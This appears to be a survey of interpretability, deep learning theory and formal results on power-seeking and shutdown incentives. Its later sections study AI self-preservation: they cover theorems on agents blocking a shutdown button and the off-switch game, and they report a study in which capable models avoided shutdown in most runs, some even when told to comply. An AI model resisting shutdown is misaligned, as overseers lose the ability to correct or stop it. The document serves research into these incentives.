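The vector *f* has many more entries than *x*. Each entry, called a latent, ideally corresponds to one feature. The columns of the dictionary *D* are the estimated directions. Training minimises the squared difference between *x* and *x̂*, plus a penalty on the total activity in *f*. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the first term is directly tied to the behaviour of the model under study.

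Sparse autoencoders use the sparsity penalty from compressed sensing, but their encoders are weaker than its decoding algorithms. The encoder applies one linear map and then a threshold, and Garg and colleagues proved that adding a threshold to a linear probe hardly increases the number of features it can decode. So a language model could store features too densely for a standard sparse autoencoder to find. Vompa proposes an encoder that repeatedly subtracts the part of the input it has already explained and encodes the remainder.

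Even a perfect reconstruction does not show that the directions are right. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a condition for identifying the right ones. If the inputs combine the true features in enough different ways, any smaller dictionary that still describes every input must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. The paper compares this to removing a word from a language, which forces speakers to use longer descriptions.

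### What the toy models showed

Superposition was a conjecture until Elhage and colleagues produced it in small networks. These networks compress a list of features into fewer dimensions, then try to reconstruct them with a linear map followed by a ReLU. An example with two features and one dimension shows why the ReLU helps. The network can store the difference *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂, then reconstruct the first feature as ReLU(*h*) and the second as ReLU(−*h*). If each feature is either 0 or 1, this fails only when both are active. For independent features that are each active 5% of the time, it fails on average for one input in 400. Without the ReLU, the best linear reconstruction from *h* explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

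Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, it stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a regular pentagon.

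Later theory explains these shapes with eigenvalues. Each feature gets a share of the available dimensions, which is smaller the more its direction overlaps with others. The share is ½ in an opposite pair and ⅖ in a pentagon, so in both arrangements the shares add up to the number of dimensions the features occupy. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that whenever the shares use up all the available dimensions, the features fall into separate eigenspaces and are evenly balanced within each one. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this geometry carries over to real networks.

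### Computing with superposed features

A network also has to compute new features from those it stores. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed a layer that computes, for every pair of *m* on/off features, whether both are on. The basic idea is to connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and have it output the number that are on minus 1, or zero if none are on, so that it responds only when at least two are on. The average output of the neurons connected to both features in a pair then indicates whether both are on. Other active features also add to some of these outputs, but the resulting error is small if few features are on. Ignoring logarithmic factors, *m*^(2/3) neurons are enough for about *m*²/2 pairs.

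Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, used a counting argument to limit how many features a network can compute. Suppose one architecture must be able to compute any list of *M* such pairs, in any order, by changing only its weights. A single set of *M* pairs has *M*! orderings, so the weights must contain at least log₂(*M*!) bits, or about 18.5 million bits for a million pairs. A layer of *n* neurons has *n*² weights, so at 8 bits per weight it needs at least 1,520 neurons to compute a million pairs. In general, *n* neurons can compute at most about *n*²/log *n* features, although *n* dimensions can represent exponentially many. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this limit.

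The limit applies to an architecture flexible enough for every list, but a particular function may need far fewer neurons. This partly explains why published bounds seem to disagree. Hänni and colleagues emulate circuits of width about *n*^1.5 with *n* neurons per layer, whereas Adler and Shavit's construction computes nearly *n*² outputs. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) links the larger figure to rounding the values after each stage. Shi and colleagues argue that rounding cannot fully explain the difference, because the two papers set different tasks.

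Training may not find such solutions. In 2025, Braun and others trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. It did better than a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. Bhagat and others then traced the advantage to a side effect of the setup, which mixed the inputs into the target outputs. Without the mixing, the network ignored half the inputs.

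In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. If half the outputs have an error of 1 and the rest have none, the mean square is 0.5, about the same as for an error of 0.7 on every output. The mean fourth power is 0.5 in the first case but 0.24 in the second, so spreading the error gives a much lower loss. The resulting network handled all 100 inputs about equally well, and each input activated its own combination of five to seven neurons. When they moved one input's activity onto another's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second input in every pair they tested. This is convincing evidence for one small network, and it shows that the result depends on the loss as well as on the number of neurons.

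### Belief states inside transformers

The theory of superposition describes how features could fit into a network, but not which features a network will have. Computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction, derives these from the training data. It models the data with a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random and emits a token at each step. The best predictor tracks its belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. If the row vector *η* is the current belief, and the matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of emitting token *x* while moving from one state to another, the new belief after token *x* is *ηT*⁽ˣ⁾, rescaled so that its entries add up to 1.

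For example, suppose a process repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random bit, and an observer doesn't know where in the cycle it is. Each position has probability ⅓. If the observer sees a 1, it could be the fixed 1, with weight ⅓, or the random bit, with weight ⅙. So the next token is the random bit with probability ⅔ and the fixed 0 with probability ⅓. If a 0 follows, the token after it is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The chance of a 1 is then ½, as it was at the start, but the observer's belief about the position is different, because one more token will now settle it for certain.

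*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) looks for belief states in a small transformer trained on a process with three hidden states. The possible beliefs about the hidden state form a fractal inside a triangle. The researchers used linear regression to predict the correct belief from the residual stream, the vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, and the predictions reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the predictions collapsed to a point. For a second process, distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs (*R*² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (*R*² of 0.31). This means the network had kept information that it did not need to predict the next token.

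In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended this to six openly available language models. They prompted each model with 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov models. Linear regression recovered the belief states with peak *R*² values between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the represented belief with another shifted the model's predictions towards those that the new belief implies, while inserting a random belief did not. However, Balcells and colleagues chose processes that language models predict well, and they acknowledge that the models may represent something else from which beliefs can be calculated.

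Belief states would take too much space if a network tracked every combination of circumstances. Five independent parts with three states each have 243 joint states, so a joint belief takes 242 numbers, but five separate beliefs take only 10. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues found that transformers used about 10 dimensions for such a process and represented the parts in perpendicular subspaces. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues found separate subspaces even when the parts were agents reacting to one another. In one such system, they could change the network's belief about one agent without changing its belief about the other, although this did not work for every process. They also found that merging some of the tokens can destroy the separation. This work uses Bayes's rule, matrix multiplication and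 regression, plus tensor products for combining the parts.

### Where the assumptions fail

A list of separate directions is an awkward way to describe beliefs, because a belief can lie anywhere in a continuous region. The same is true of some concepts in language models, such as the days of the week, which researchers have found arranged in a circle. A sparse autoencoder tends to cover such a shape with many latents, each responding to a small part of it, so no single latent reveals the whole shape.

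Sparse autoencoders can also fail when every feature is a direction. In feature splitting, a general latent breaks up into specific ones, so that there are separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general. This can happen even when the data contains no more specific features to find. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with data generated from two features, in which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two.

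Feature absorption makes a general latent fail to activate on some of the cases it should cover. Suppose one latent stands for "begins with S" and another for the word "short". On the word "short", both should be active, which adds 2 units of penalty. But if the direction for "short" also includes the direction for "begins with S", the first latent can stay inactive, and the reconstruction is equally good with a penalty of only 1. Chanin and others found this failure on the word "short" in a sparse autoencoder trained on the language model Gemma 2. Across many dictionaries, the average absorption rates they measured for first letters reached about 35%. Someone who uses a general latent to monitor a model for a dangerous concept could therefore miss the specific cases that have their own latents.

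*C²R* (2026) attributes both problems to penalties that treat each input separately, and adds a term that encourages consistent use of latents across inputs. The two directions in the absorption example can be perpendicular, so the penalty can produce the gap without any superposition, and these failures are therefore not evidence against superposition.

It is also hard to tell whether a dictionary has found real features. In a 2026 study by Korznikov and others, sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. Tests that change a few latents and check for a specific effect on the model's behaviour can distinguish the two better.

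## What do physics and random matrices contribute to deep learning theory?

Deep learning theorists study how training produces a network, while interpretability researchers examine the network after training. The theorists borrow much of their mathematics from statistical physics, which predicts the behaviour of very large systems from a few averages. Readers need linear algebra, probability and differential equations to follow the main ideas, and graduate-level probability to follow rigorous proofs. Much of the research, however, consists of approximate calculations that theorists check against experiments.

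### Why large systems can be simpler

The ideal gas law accurately relates the pressure, volume and temperature of the air in a room without anyone having to track every molecule. Physicists derive the law by letting the number of particles go to infinity, so that random differences average out. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same strategy for neural networks. The average of 10,000 independent contributions typically varies by only 1% as much as a single contribution, so a layer with 10,000 neurons may behave almost predictably even though its initial weights are random.

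Many theorists believe that a real network approximates an infinite one, much as the grid in a weather model approximates a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the discretization hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it.

### Training as kernel regression

The gradient of a network's output *f*(*x*) lists how fast the output changes with each parameter. The neural tangent kernel compares two inputs by taking the inner product of their gradients:

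*K*(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*′).

If this number is large, a training step that corrects the output on *x*′ also changes the output on *x* a lot.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that as a network's layers become infinitely wide, the kernel stops depending on the random initial weights and stays constant during training. Training then amounts to kernel regression, an older method that makes predictions from similarities between inputs. For squared-error loss and small steps, the vector *r* of errors on the training examples follows a linear differential equation,

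d*r*/d*t* = −*ηKr*,

where *η* is the learning rate and the matrix *K* contains the kernel's value for each pair of examples. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue *λ*, the error shrinks as e^(−*ηλt*).

Suppose two inputs are similar, and *K* has rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05). The eigenvector (1, 1) has eigenvalue 10 and (1, −1) has eigenvalue 0.1. The right answers are 1 and 0, the network starts by giving 0 for both, and *η* is 0.1. At time 5, the outputs are 0.52 and 0.47. The network has learned the average of the two answers but almost nothing about the difference between them. The outputs don't reach 0.997 and 0.003 until around time 500, because the second eigenvalue is 100 times smaller and learning along its eigenvector takes 100 times as long.

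Kernel theory can predict results on real images. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) predicts how a kernel's test error falls as the training set grows, using the covariance of the images and a polynomial decomposition of the target function. The predictions were accurate on several image datasets, including ImageNet. Ordinary networks whose features changed during training also learned the polynomials in the predicted order.

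### Lazy and rich training

The kernel stays constant because each weight in a very wide network barely has to change during training. Suppose the output is the sum of 10,000 neurons' contributions divided by 100, the square root of the width. If every contribution changes by 0.01 in the right direction, the output changes by 1. The network can therefore fit its data while its internal features stay almost the same, which theorists call lazy training.

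If the sum is divided by 10,000 instead, every contribution has to change by 1 to have the same effect. The features must then adapt to the data, which is called rich training. Both infinitely wide and small networks can train either way, depending on this scaling. Simon and colleagues trained a network of 200 neurons to imitate one with three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the neurons' weights grew and gathered around the three target directions. With a multiplier of 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell.

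Lazy training is easier to analyse but often learns less from the same data. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained networks to tell dogs from horses in small images. The test error fell as a power of the number of training images, with an exponent of 0.307 for a real network and 0.213 for its infinite-width kernel. At those rates, halving the error takes about 10 times as much data for the network and 26 times as much for the kernel. With 4,000 training images, widening the network first lowered its test error, then raised it towards the kernel's. Vyas and colleagues chose the scaling that leads to the kernel limit, so their result doesn't show that widening networks hurts in general.

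### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network has several layers of weights with no nonlinear functions between them. It can compute only linear functions, but its training is nonlinear because the weights multiply one another. This makes it the standard solvable model of rich training.

The smallest example predicts *abx*, and the right answer is *sx*. If *a* and *b* start equal, they stay equal, and with a learning rate of 1 their product *u* = *ab* follows

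d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*).

This is the equation for a population that grows exponentially and then levels off. When *u* starts near zero, it barely changes for a while and then rises quickly to *s*. Starting from 0.001, a component of strength 3 is half learned at time 1.3 and one of strength 1 at time 3.5. If *u* starts 1,000 times smaller, these times become 2.5 and 6.9, but the rises take no longer.

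In a larger network with suitable data and initial weights, the equations separate into one of this kind for each singular mode, an independent component of the relation between inputs and outputs. Andrew Saxe and others showed in 2014 that such networks learn the strongest components first. The loss therefore falls in steps, even though the data and the learning rate stay the same. Nonlinear networks also tend to learn simpler functions first, but there is no general solvable model yet for networks that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights.

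### Mean-field methods and phase transitions

Mean-field methods replace individual neurons with a probability distribution over neurons. Each neuron responds to the average behaviour of the others, and the theorist looks for an average that matches the one these responses produce.

The textbook example is a magnet. Each atom tends to line up with the average magnetisation *m*, while heat disturbs it, and in suitable units *m* must satisfy *m* = tanh(*m*/*T*) at temperature *T*. When *T* is 1 or more, the only solution is zero. As *T* falls below 1, two other solutions appear, and at *T* = 2/3 they are about ±0.86. Physicists call it a phase transition when a smooth change in temperature produces a new kind of behaviour like this.

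*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) compares this to the start of rich training, when neurons that began in random directions specialise in different features. Whether the change is sharp or gradual depends on the model. In this comparison, the loss corresponds to energy, and the noise from training on small batches of data corresponds to temperature. But this noise varies with direction and with the current weights, so a network need not settle into the equilibrium distribution of a physical system at fixed temperature. The free energy formula in singular learning theory describes such an equilibrium distribution, so it may not describe networks trained this way.

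### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but performs well on new data only much later, often after a sudden improvement. Researchers first saw this in 2022 on small arithmetic tasks. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) explains the delay as a slow transition from fitting the data with the network's initial features to learning better ones.

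Their main example has a target that depends on the square of a single linear combination of the inputs. With 100 inputs and the activation function *h* + *h*²/4, the initial kernel's eigenvalue is 0.01 for linear functions and 0.0001 for quadratic ones. The network therefore starts by fitting linear functions, which don't help with this target, and its test loss rises. Later its weights line up with the right combination and the test loss falls. Ignoring constant factors, a purely lazy network would need about 10,000 examples to learn the target, while a rich one could learn it from about 100. Grokking is possible when the number of examples is between these two. With far fewer examples the network never generalises, and with far more the training and test losses fall together.

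If this account is right, making a network less lazy should remove the delay. Kumar and colleagues changed only the output multiplier, and a small enough value eliminated grokking on handwritten digits and in a one-layer transformer learning modular addition. *Position* (2025) concludes that grokking results from poor initialisation and that smaller initial weights or larger targets can prevent it.

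Earlier explanations relied on weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights. Kumar and colleagues found grokking without weight decay, in networks whose weights grew overall, so grokking doesn't require shrinking weights. But *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) notes that without weight decay the transition tends to come later and be less sharp, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal role of weight size as unclear. The experiments with the multiplier are strong evidence for the lazy-to-rich account on small tasks, but the theory doesn't predict exactly how long the delay will be or how much data it requires.

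### Separating structure from noise with random matrices

Random matrix theory describes the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries. Suppose a researcher measures 250 independent quantities, each with variance 1, on 1,000 occasions. Every eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix is 1, but the eigenvalues calculated from the data spread out. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, they fill the range from (1 − √*c*)² to (1 + √*c*)², where *c* is the number of quantities divided by the number of occasions. Here *c* is 0.25, so the range is 0.25 to 2.25.

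*Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this range as a reference for noise in a network's activations. In the example, an eigenvalue well above 2.25 would indicate real structure. A single direction with a true variance of 3 produces a separate eigenvalue near 3.4, but one with a true variance below 1 + √*c*, or 1.5, does not produce a separate eigenvalue, so weak structure can go undetected.

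A similar law describes the singular values of weight matrices, which measure how much a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) applied it to the language models BERT, Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B. Random initial weights follow the law, so departures from it after training suggest where the network has learned. In one BERT layer, the directions whose singular values fell outside the predicted range had cosines above 0.5 with the main directions of the layer's activations, while the best match for a random direction in 768 dimensions would be little more than 0.1. The matrices that process the output of attention stayed close to random.

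Some of the informative directions had unusually small singular values, and removing those directions after fine-tuning badly damaged performance. Staats and colleagues warn that compressing an aligned model this way might damage its alignment. The warning is reasonable, but they measured only the models' performance and did not test whether the models behaved safely.

Other researchers try to judge a whole model from its weights. In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) derived a score that can be computed from the final layer's eigenvalues without any data. Lower scores tended to go with higher accuracy, with rank correlations of −0.71 for a large set of image classifiers, −0.66 for six Pythia models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. The image result is the most convincing, because random orderings of only six models would give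 correlations at least as strong, in either direction, about 18% of the time for Pythia and 10% for Qwen3.5. The score also failed for vision transformers and for networks that randomly switch off features before the final layer during training.

The Marchenko–Pastur law assumes a matrix with independent entries, which the matrices of trained networks don't have. Huang and Deng point out that the matrix of second derivatives of a trained network's loss has more large eigenvalues than the law predicts.

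### Predictions about real training runs

One successful prediction concerns the learning rate, *η*. If the loss is ½*hw*², each step of gradient descent multiplies *w* by 1 − *ηh*. When the curvature *h* exceeds 2/*η*, each step overshoots the minimum and leaves *w* farther from it. At a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200. In real networks trained on all their data at once, the largest curvature typically rises to about 2/*η* and stays there, a state called the edge of stability. The weights oscillate, which pushes them towards flatter regions and keeps training from diverging. Simon and colleagues report that equations based on this effect closely match the path of the weights in realistic networks, though why the curvature rises is still unexplained.

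Infinite-width theory has also saved developers money. The best learning rate normally changes with a network's width, but a scaling rule called the maximal update parameterization, which keeps networks learning features at every width, makes the best rate nearly constant. Developers can therefore tune a small model and use the same settings for a large one. The theory describes the infinite-width limit and doesn't fully explain why the rule works so well at practical widths.

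A harder problem is to predict scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as a power of the amount of data. Some proposed explanations rely on superposition, others on patterns in the data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculate the exponent from two measurements of the text:

1. The correlation between tokens *n* places apart falls as *n*^(−*β*).
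2. A model trained on *P* tokens can detect a correlation only if it is larger than the sampling noise, which is about *P*^(−1/2). So the model can use context up to a distance of about *P*^(1/(2*β*)).
3. The uncertainty about the next token that more context could remove falls as *n*^(−*γ*).
4. Combining these, the part of the loss that more data can remove falls as *P*^(−*γ*/(2*β*)).

For a collection of simple stories, *γ* was 0.325. If *β* were 1, a model with 100 times as much data could use context 10 times as long, and the removable loss would fall by just over half. With the measured exponents, the formula matched the results of GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models on both the stories and Wikipedia articles, with no adjustable parameters. The formula assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context within its reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for kernel methods,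 so the formula's success depends on the kind of learning that the kernel limit omits. They tested only two fairly small datasets, and nobody can yet predict such exponents reliably across realistic settings.

### What alignment researchers use, and why physicists can start quickly

The most direct use is data attribution, or tracing a model's behaviour to particular training examples. When training is nearly lazy, a small step on example *x*′ changes the output on *x* by −*ηK*(*x*, *x*′) times the error on *x*′. Researchers can use this to estimate which examples encouraged an unwanted answer. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning language models is close to lazy, so the estimate is more plausible for fine-tuning than for a whole training run, during which the kernel changes a lot.

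Research on sudden learning is relevant to deciding when to test a model. In grokking, training loss is already low before the new ability appears, so a developer who watches only training loss could miss it. Simon and colleagues also hope to derive the assumptions of interpretability, such as features being directions, from how networks train. They accept that a theory of averages cannot by itself determine what a feature means. Such a theory is even further from describing a model's goals, which alignment researchers most want to understand.

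Physicists have studied neural networks since the 1980s. A physics degree covers eigenvalues, differential equations and statistical mechanics, but rarely provability logic or the functional analysis behind infra-Bayesianism. Physicists are also used to making an approximation and testing it, which suits a field where experiments are easy to run and every weight can be measured. For newcomers from any background, the only definite requirements Simon and colleagues list are a firm grasp of undergraduate mathematics, familiarity with deep learning and a desire to learn.

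Physicists have to check that their assumptions hold for neural networks. An early argument that bad local minima are extremely rare relied on an analogy between a network's loss and the energy of a spin glass, a disordered magnet. Huang and Deng note that the argument assumes independence between variables, which nobody has verified for practical networks.

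## What mathematics lies behind results on power-seeking, shutdown and incentives?

Deep learning theory cannot yet describe a trained model's goals. Another line of research takes a goal as given and works out what an agent with that goal would gain by keeping its options open, avoiding shutdown or influencing people. Most of the results concern Markov decision processes, small games or causal graphs. A reader who knows basic probability can follow many of the proofs, but judging whether the assumptions fit real AI systems is usually harder.

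### Why most reward functions favour keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) asks which actions are optimal for most reward functions. Suppose an agent must go left or right. Left leads to state A, where the agent stays forever. Right leads to a junction, from which the agent can go to B or C and stay there forever. The agent maximizes its long-run average reward, so its best choice is to go to whichever of the three states has the highest reward.

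If the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each of the three states is equally likely to have the highest reward. Two of them are on the right, so going right is optimal with probability 2/3, whatever the distribution. This holds even though the agent doesn't value options for their own sake.

Turner and colleagues measure a state's power by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over reward functions:

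POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *γ* is the discount factor, *V*\*(*s*) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward of *s*, which the agent gets whatever it does next. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, state A has a power of ½, the average of one draw, and the junction has a power of ⅔, the average of the larger of two draws.

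The result doesn't depend on random rewards. For example, a reward function might give 3 to A, 2 to B and 1 to C. There are six ways to assign these rewards to the states, and going right is optimal in four of them. For any reward function, swapping the rewards of A and B turns every assignment that makes A the best state into one that makes B the best, and different assignments remain different after the swap. So at least as many assignments favour right as favour left, and those that make C the best state also favour right.

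The general theorems apply the same idea to whole policies. Each policy has a vector of how often it visits each state, with later visits discounted, and its total reward is the inner product of this vector with the vector of rewards. Suppose the vectors available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with the states relabelled. Then, under some further conditions, the first action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as the second is. A similar theorem for long-run average reward compares the sets of cycles in which the agent could end up.

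Such models often represent shutdown as a single terminal state. If an agent could instead settle in any of 999 other states, and rewards were independent draws as before, shutdown would be best for only one reward function in 1,000. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, where a player caught by the ghosts goes to a "game over" state but a surviving player can reach thousands of outcomes. Staying alive is therefore best under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

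An action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. In another of the paper's examples, going north leads to a state with a power of ¾ and going north-east to one with a power of ⅔, but north is optimal for only a third of reward functions. This is possible because power averages the size of the possible rewards, while the probability that an action is optimal depends only on how often it is best.

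### Do trained agents resemble random reward maximisers?

The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. They also give every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, whereas designers try to choose a good one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

Turner later became much more critical. In a 2024 LessWrong essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems because he had accepted the idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to maximise reward. He argues that reward in modern training algorithms controls how strongly each example changes the network's parameters and need not become the network's goal. He still thinks the theorems are interesting as results about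 agents that choose plans using an internal goal.

He also rejects the step from "most functions have this property" to "training will probably produce a function with this property". There are 100 million pairs of four-digit numbers. Almost every function that correctly adds 992 of these pairs is wrong on nearly all the rest, yet a network trained on 992 examples learned to generalise.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to bring the theory closer to trained systems. They assume that an agent behaves optimally in the situations its training covered, and that it is equally likely to have learned any reward function consistent with that behaviour. The agent then meets a new situation, where it can shut down or go to a state it can keep revisiting. Suppose shutdown gives a one-time reward of 5, while the other state gives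 1 per visit and the discounted visits add up to 3. Shutting down earns 5 and continuing earns 3. Swapping the two rewards makes shutting down earn 1 and continuing earn 15.

Both reward functions fit the training equally well, because training never reached either state. So for every reward function that favours shutdown, there is an equally likely one that doesn't, and each additional state that the agent can revisit provides another such function. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and assumes that the agent gives enough weight to future reward.

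Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the assumption of equal likelihood. An AI that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake, even if it has never met one, because it has learned what theft is. Similarly, an agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests may honour a new one. This objection seems right, especially because networks tend to learn simpler functions first. Trained models sometimes generalise badly, but we cannot work out how often by counting reward functions.

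*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a more modest version of the idea that power is useful for many goals. It uses decision theory to define three versions of this claim, differing in strength, and argues that the claim predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

### The off-switch game

An agent that is unsure what people want may have a reason to accept shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot whose objective is to maximise a human's utility and which is considering an action worth *U* to her. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

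Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a rational human is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she allows the action only when it is good.

The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone. In general, deferring to a rational human is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which is never less than either 0 or the average of *U*. If the robot is certain that *U* is 10, acting and deferring are both worth 10, so it has no incentive to defer.

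The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

This is better than acting only when *e* is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, the limit on *e* falls to 0.05. When the stakes are equal on both sides, as here, the robot defers exactly when the human's error rate is lower than the robot's own would be. A human who presses the switch at random gives the robot no information, so deferring to her is never better than the best of the other options.

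Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a formula for a robot whose belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

gain from deferring = *σ*² × E[π′(*U*)] − |*μ*| × P(*C*).

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, π′ is its slope, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's choices depend closely on *U*. The second is the expected loss if she overruled the robot at random. The proof uses Stein's lemma, a standard identity for normal distributions. One example in the paper is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what to do and the toddler doesn't, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

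*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, because it would then make worse decisions. The model also assumes that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about *U*. If the robot had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, learn more, then decide for itself.

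*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two more reasons why an agent might not defer. First, it might not value learning. Free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that follows Bayes's rule and maximises expected utility, but this need not hold for agents that decide in other ways. Second, the agent might not be certain of learning what people actually prefer. This resembles the problem of human error, since an agent that misreads a good answer loses the benefit of it.

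### Theorems about shutdown

In the off-switch game, the robot wants what the human wants but is unsure what that is. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) considers agents with other goals. He asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. These requirements are narrower than corrigibility, which also requires an agent not to deceive its programmers, to repair safety measures that break, and to preserve people's ability to correct it.

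Thornley's first theorem concerns an agent that can raise or lower the probability that someone presses the button. It makes six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two lotteries.
- Moving probability between outcomes that it likes equally makes no difference to it.
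- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
- It doesn't care whether it tampered with the button, only about what follows.

Suppose the button has a 50% chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone, 10% if the agent blocks it and 90% if the agent presses it. If continuing is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown 4, these choices have expected values of 7, 9.4 and 4.6, so the agent blocks the button. If the values are swapped, it presses the button. The theorem holds without numerical utilities. By the last assumption, the three choices differ only in the probabilities they give to the same two prospects, so an agent that prefers one prospect will always choose the action that makes it most likely.

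An agent that is willing to give up reward to manipulate the shutdown button will give up more if it is more patient. For example, if an agent receives a reward of 1 for each day it keeps running, avoiding permanent shutdown is worth 10 to it with a daily discount factor of 0.9, and 100 with a factor of 0.99. Thornley proves a general version of this trade-off.

Thorstad accepts the first theorem for the sake of argument, but notes that it omits what an agent learns from a request to shut down. Suppose continuing is normally worth 10, but has a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000. Continuing has an expected value of about 9, so an agent that values shutdown at 0 prefers to continue. If a request from a worried human raises the probability of catastrophe to 5%, the expected value of continuing falls to about −40, and the agent prefers to shut down. An agent that cares about human wishes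 may also reject the last assumption, since blocking the button after such a request means disobeying someone.

This reply works only if the agent shares enough of our values to regard the catastrophe as bad. Thorstad thinks people who fear shutdown resistance should have to show that an agent wouldn't, because failing to do exactly what we want is very different from caring so little about what we value. But a shutdown button is most useful when training has failed to give the agent good values, and we can't learn from the theorem how often that will happen.

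Experiments haven't settled this either. Thorstad describes a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and others in which models solving maths problems learned that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable of the 13 models avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5, 2% for o3 and 72% for Grok 4. In a separate test of three leading models, Google DeepMind researchers eliminated the resistance by explaining exactly how to comply. Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain much of the resistance, though none of the tasks involved serious harm.

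### Designing agents that accept shutdown

Thornley's first theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference between being shut down and continuing. But a further theorem shows that, under conditions that seem harmless, agents usually have such a preference. An exactly indifferent agent would prefer a later shutdown if it came with one extra coin, but an agent with a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, might still have no preference.

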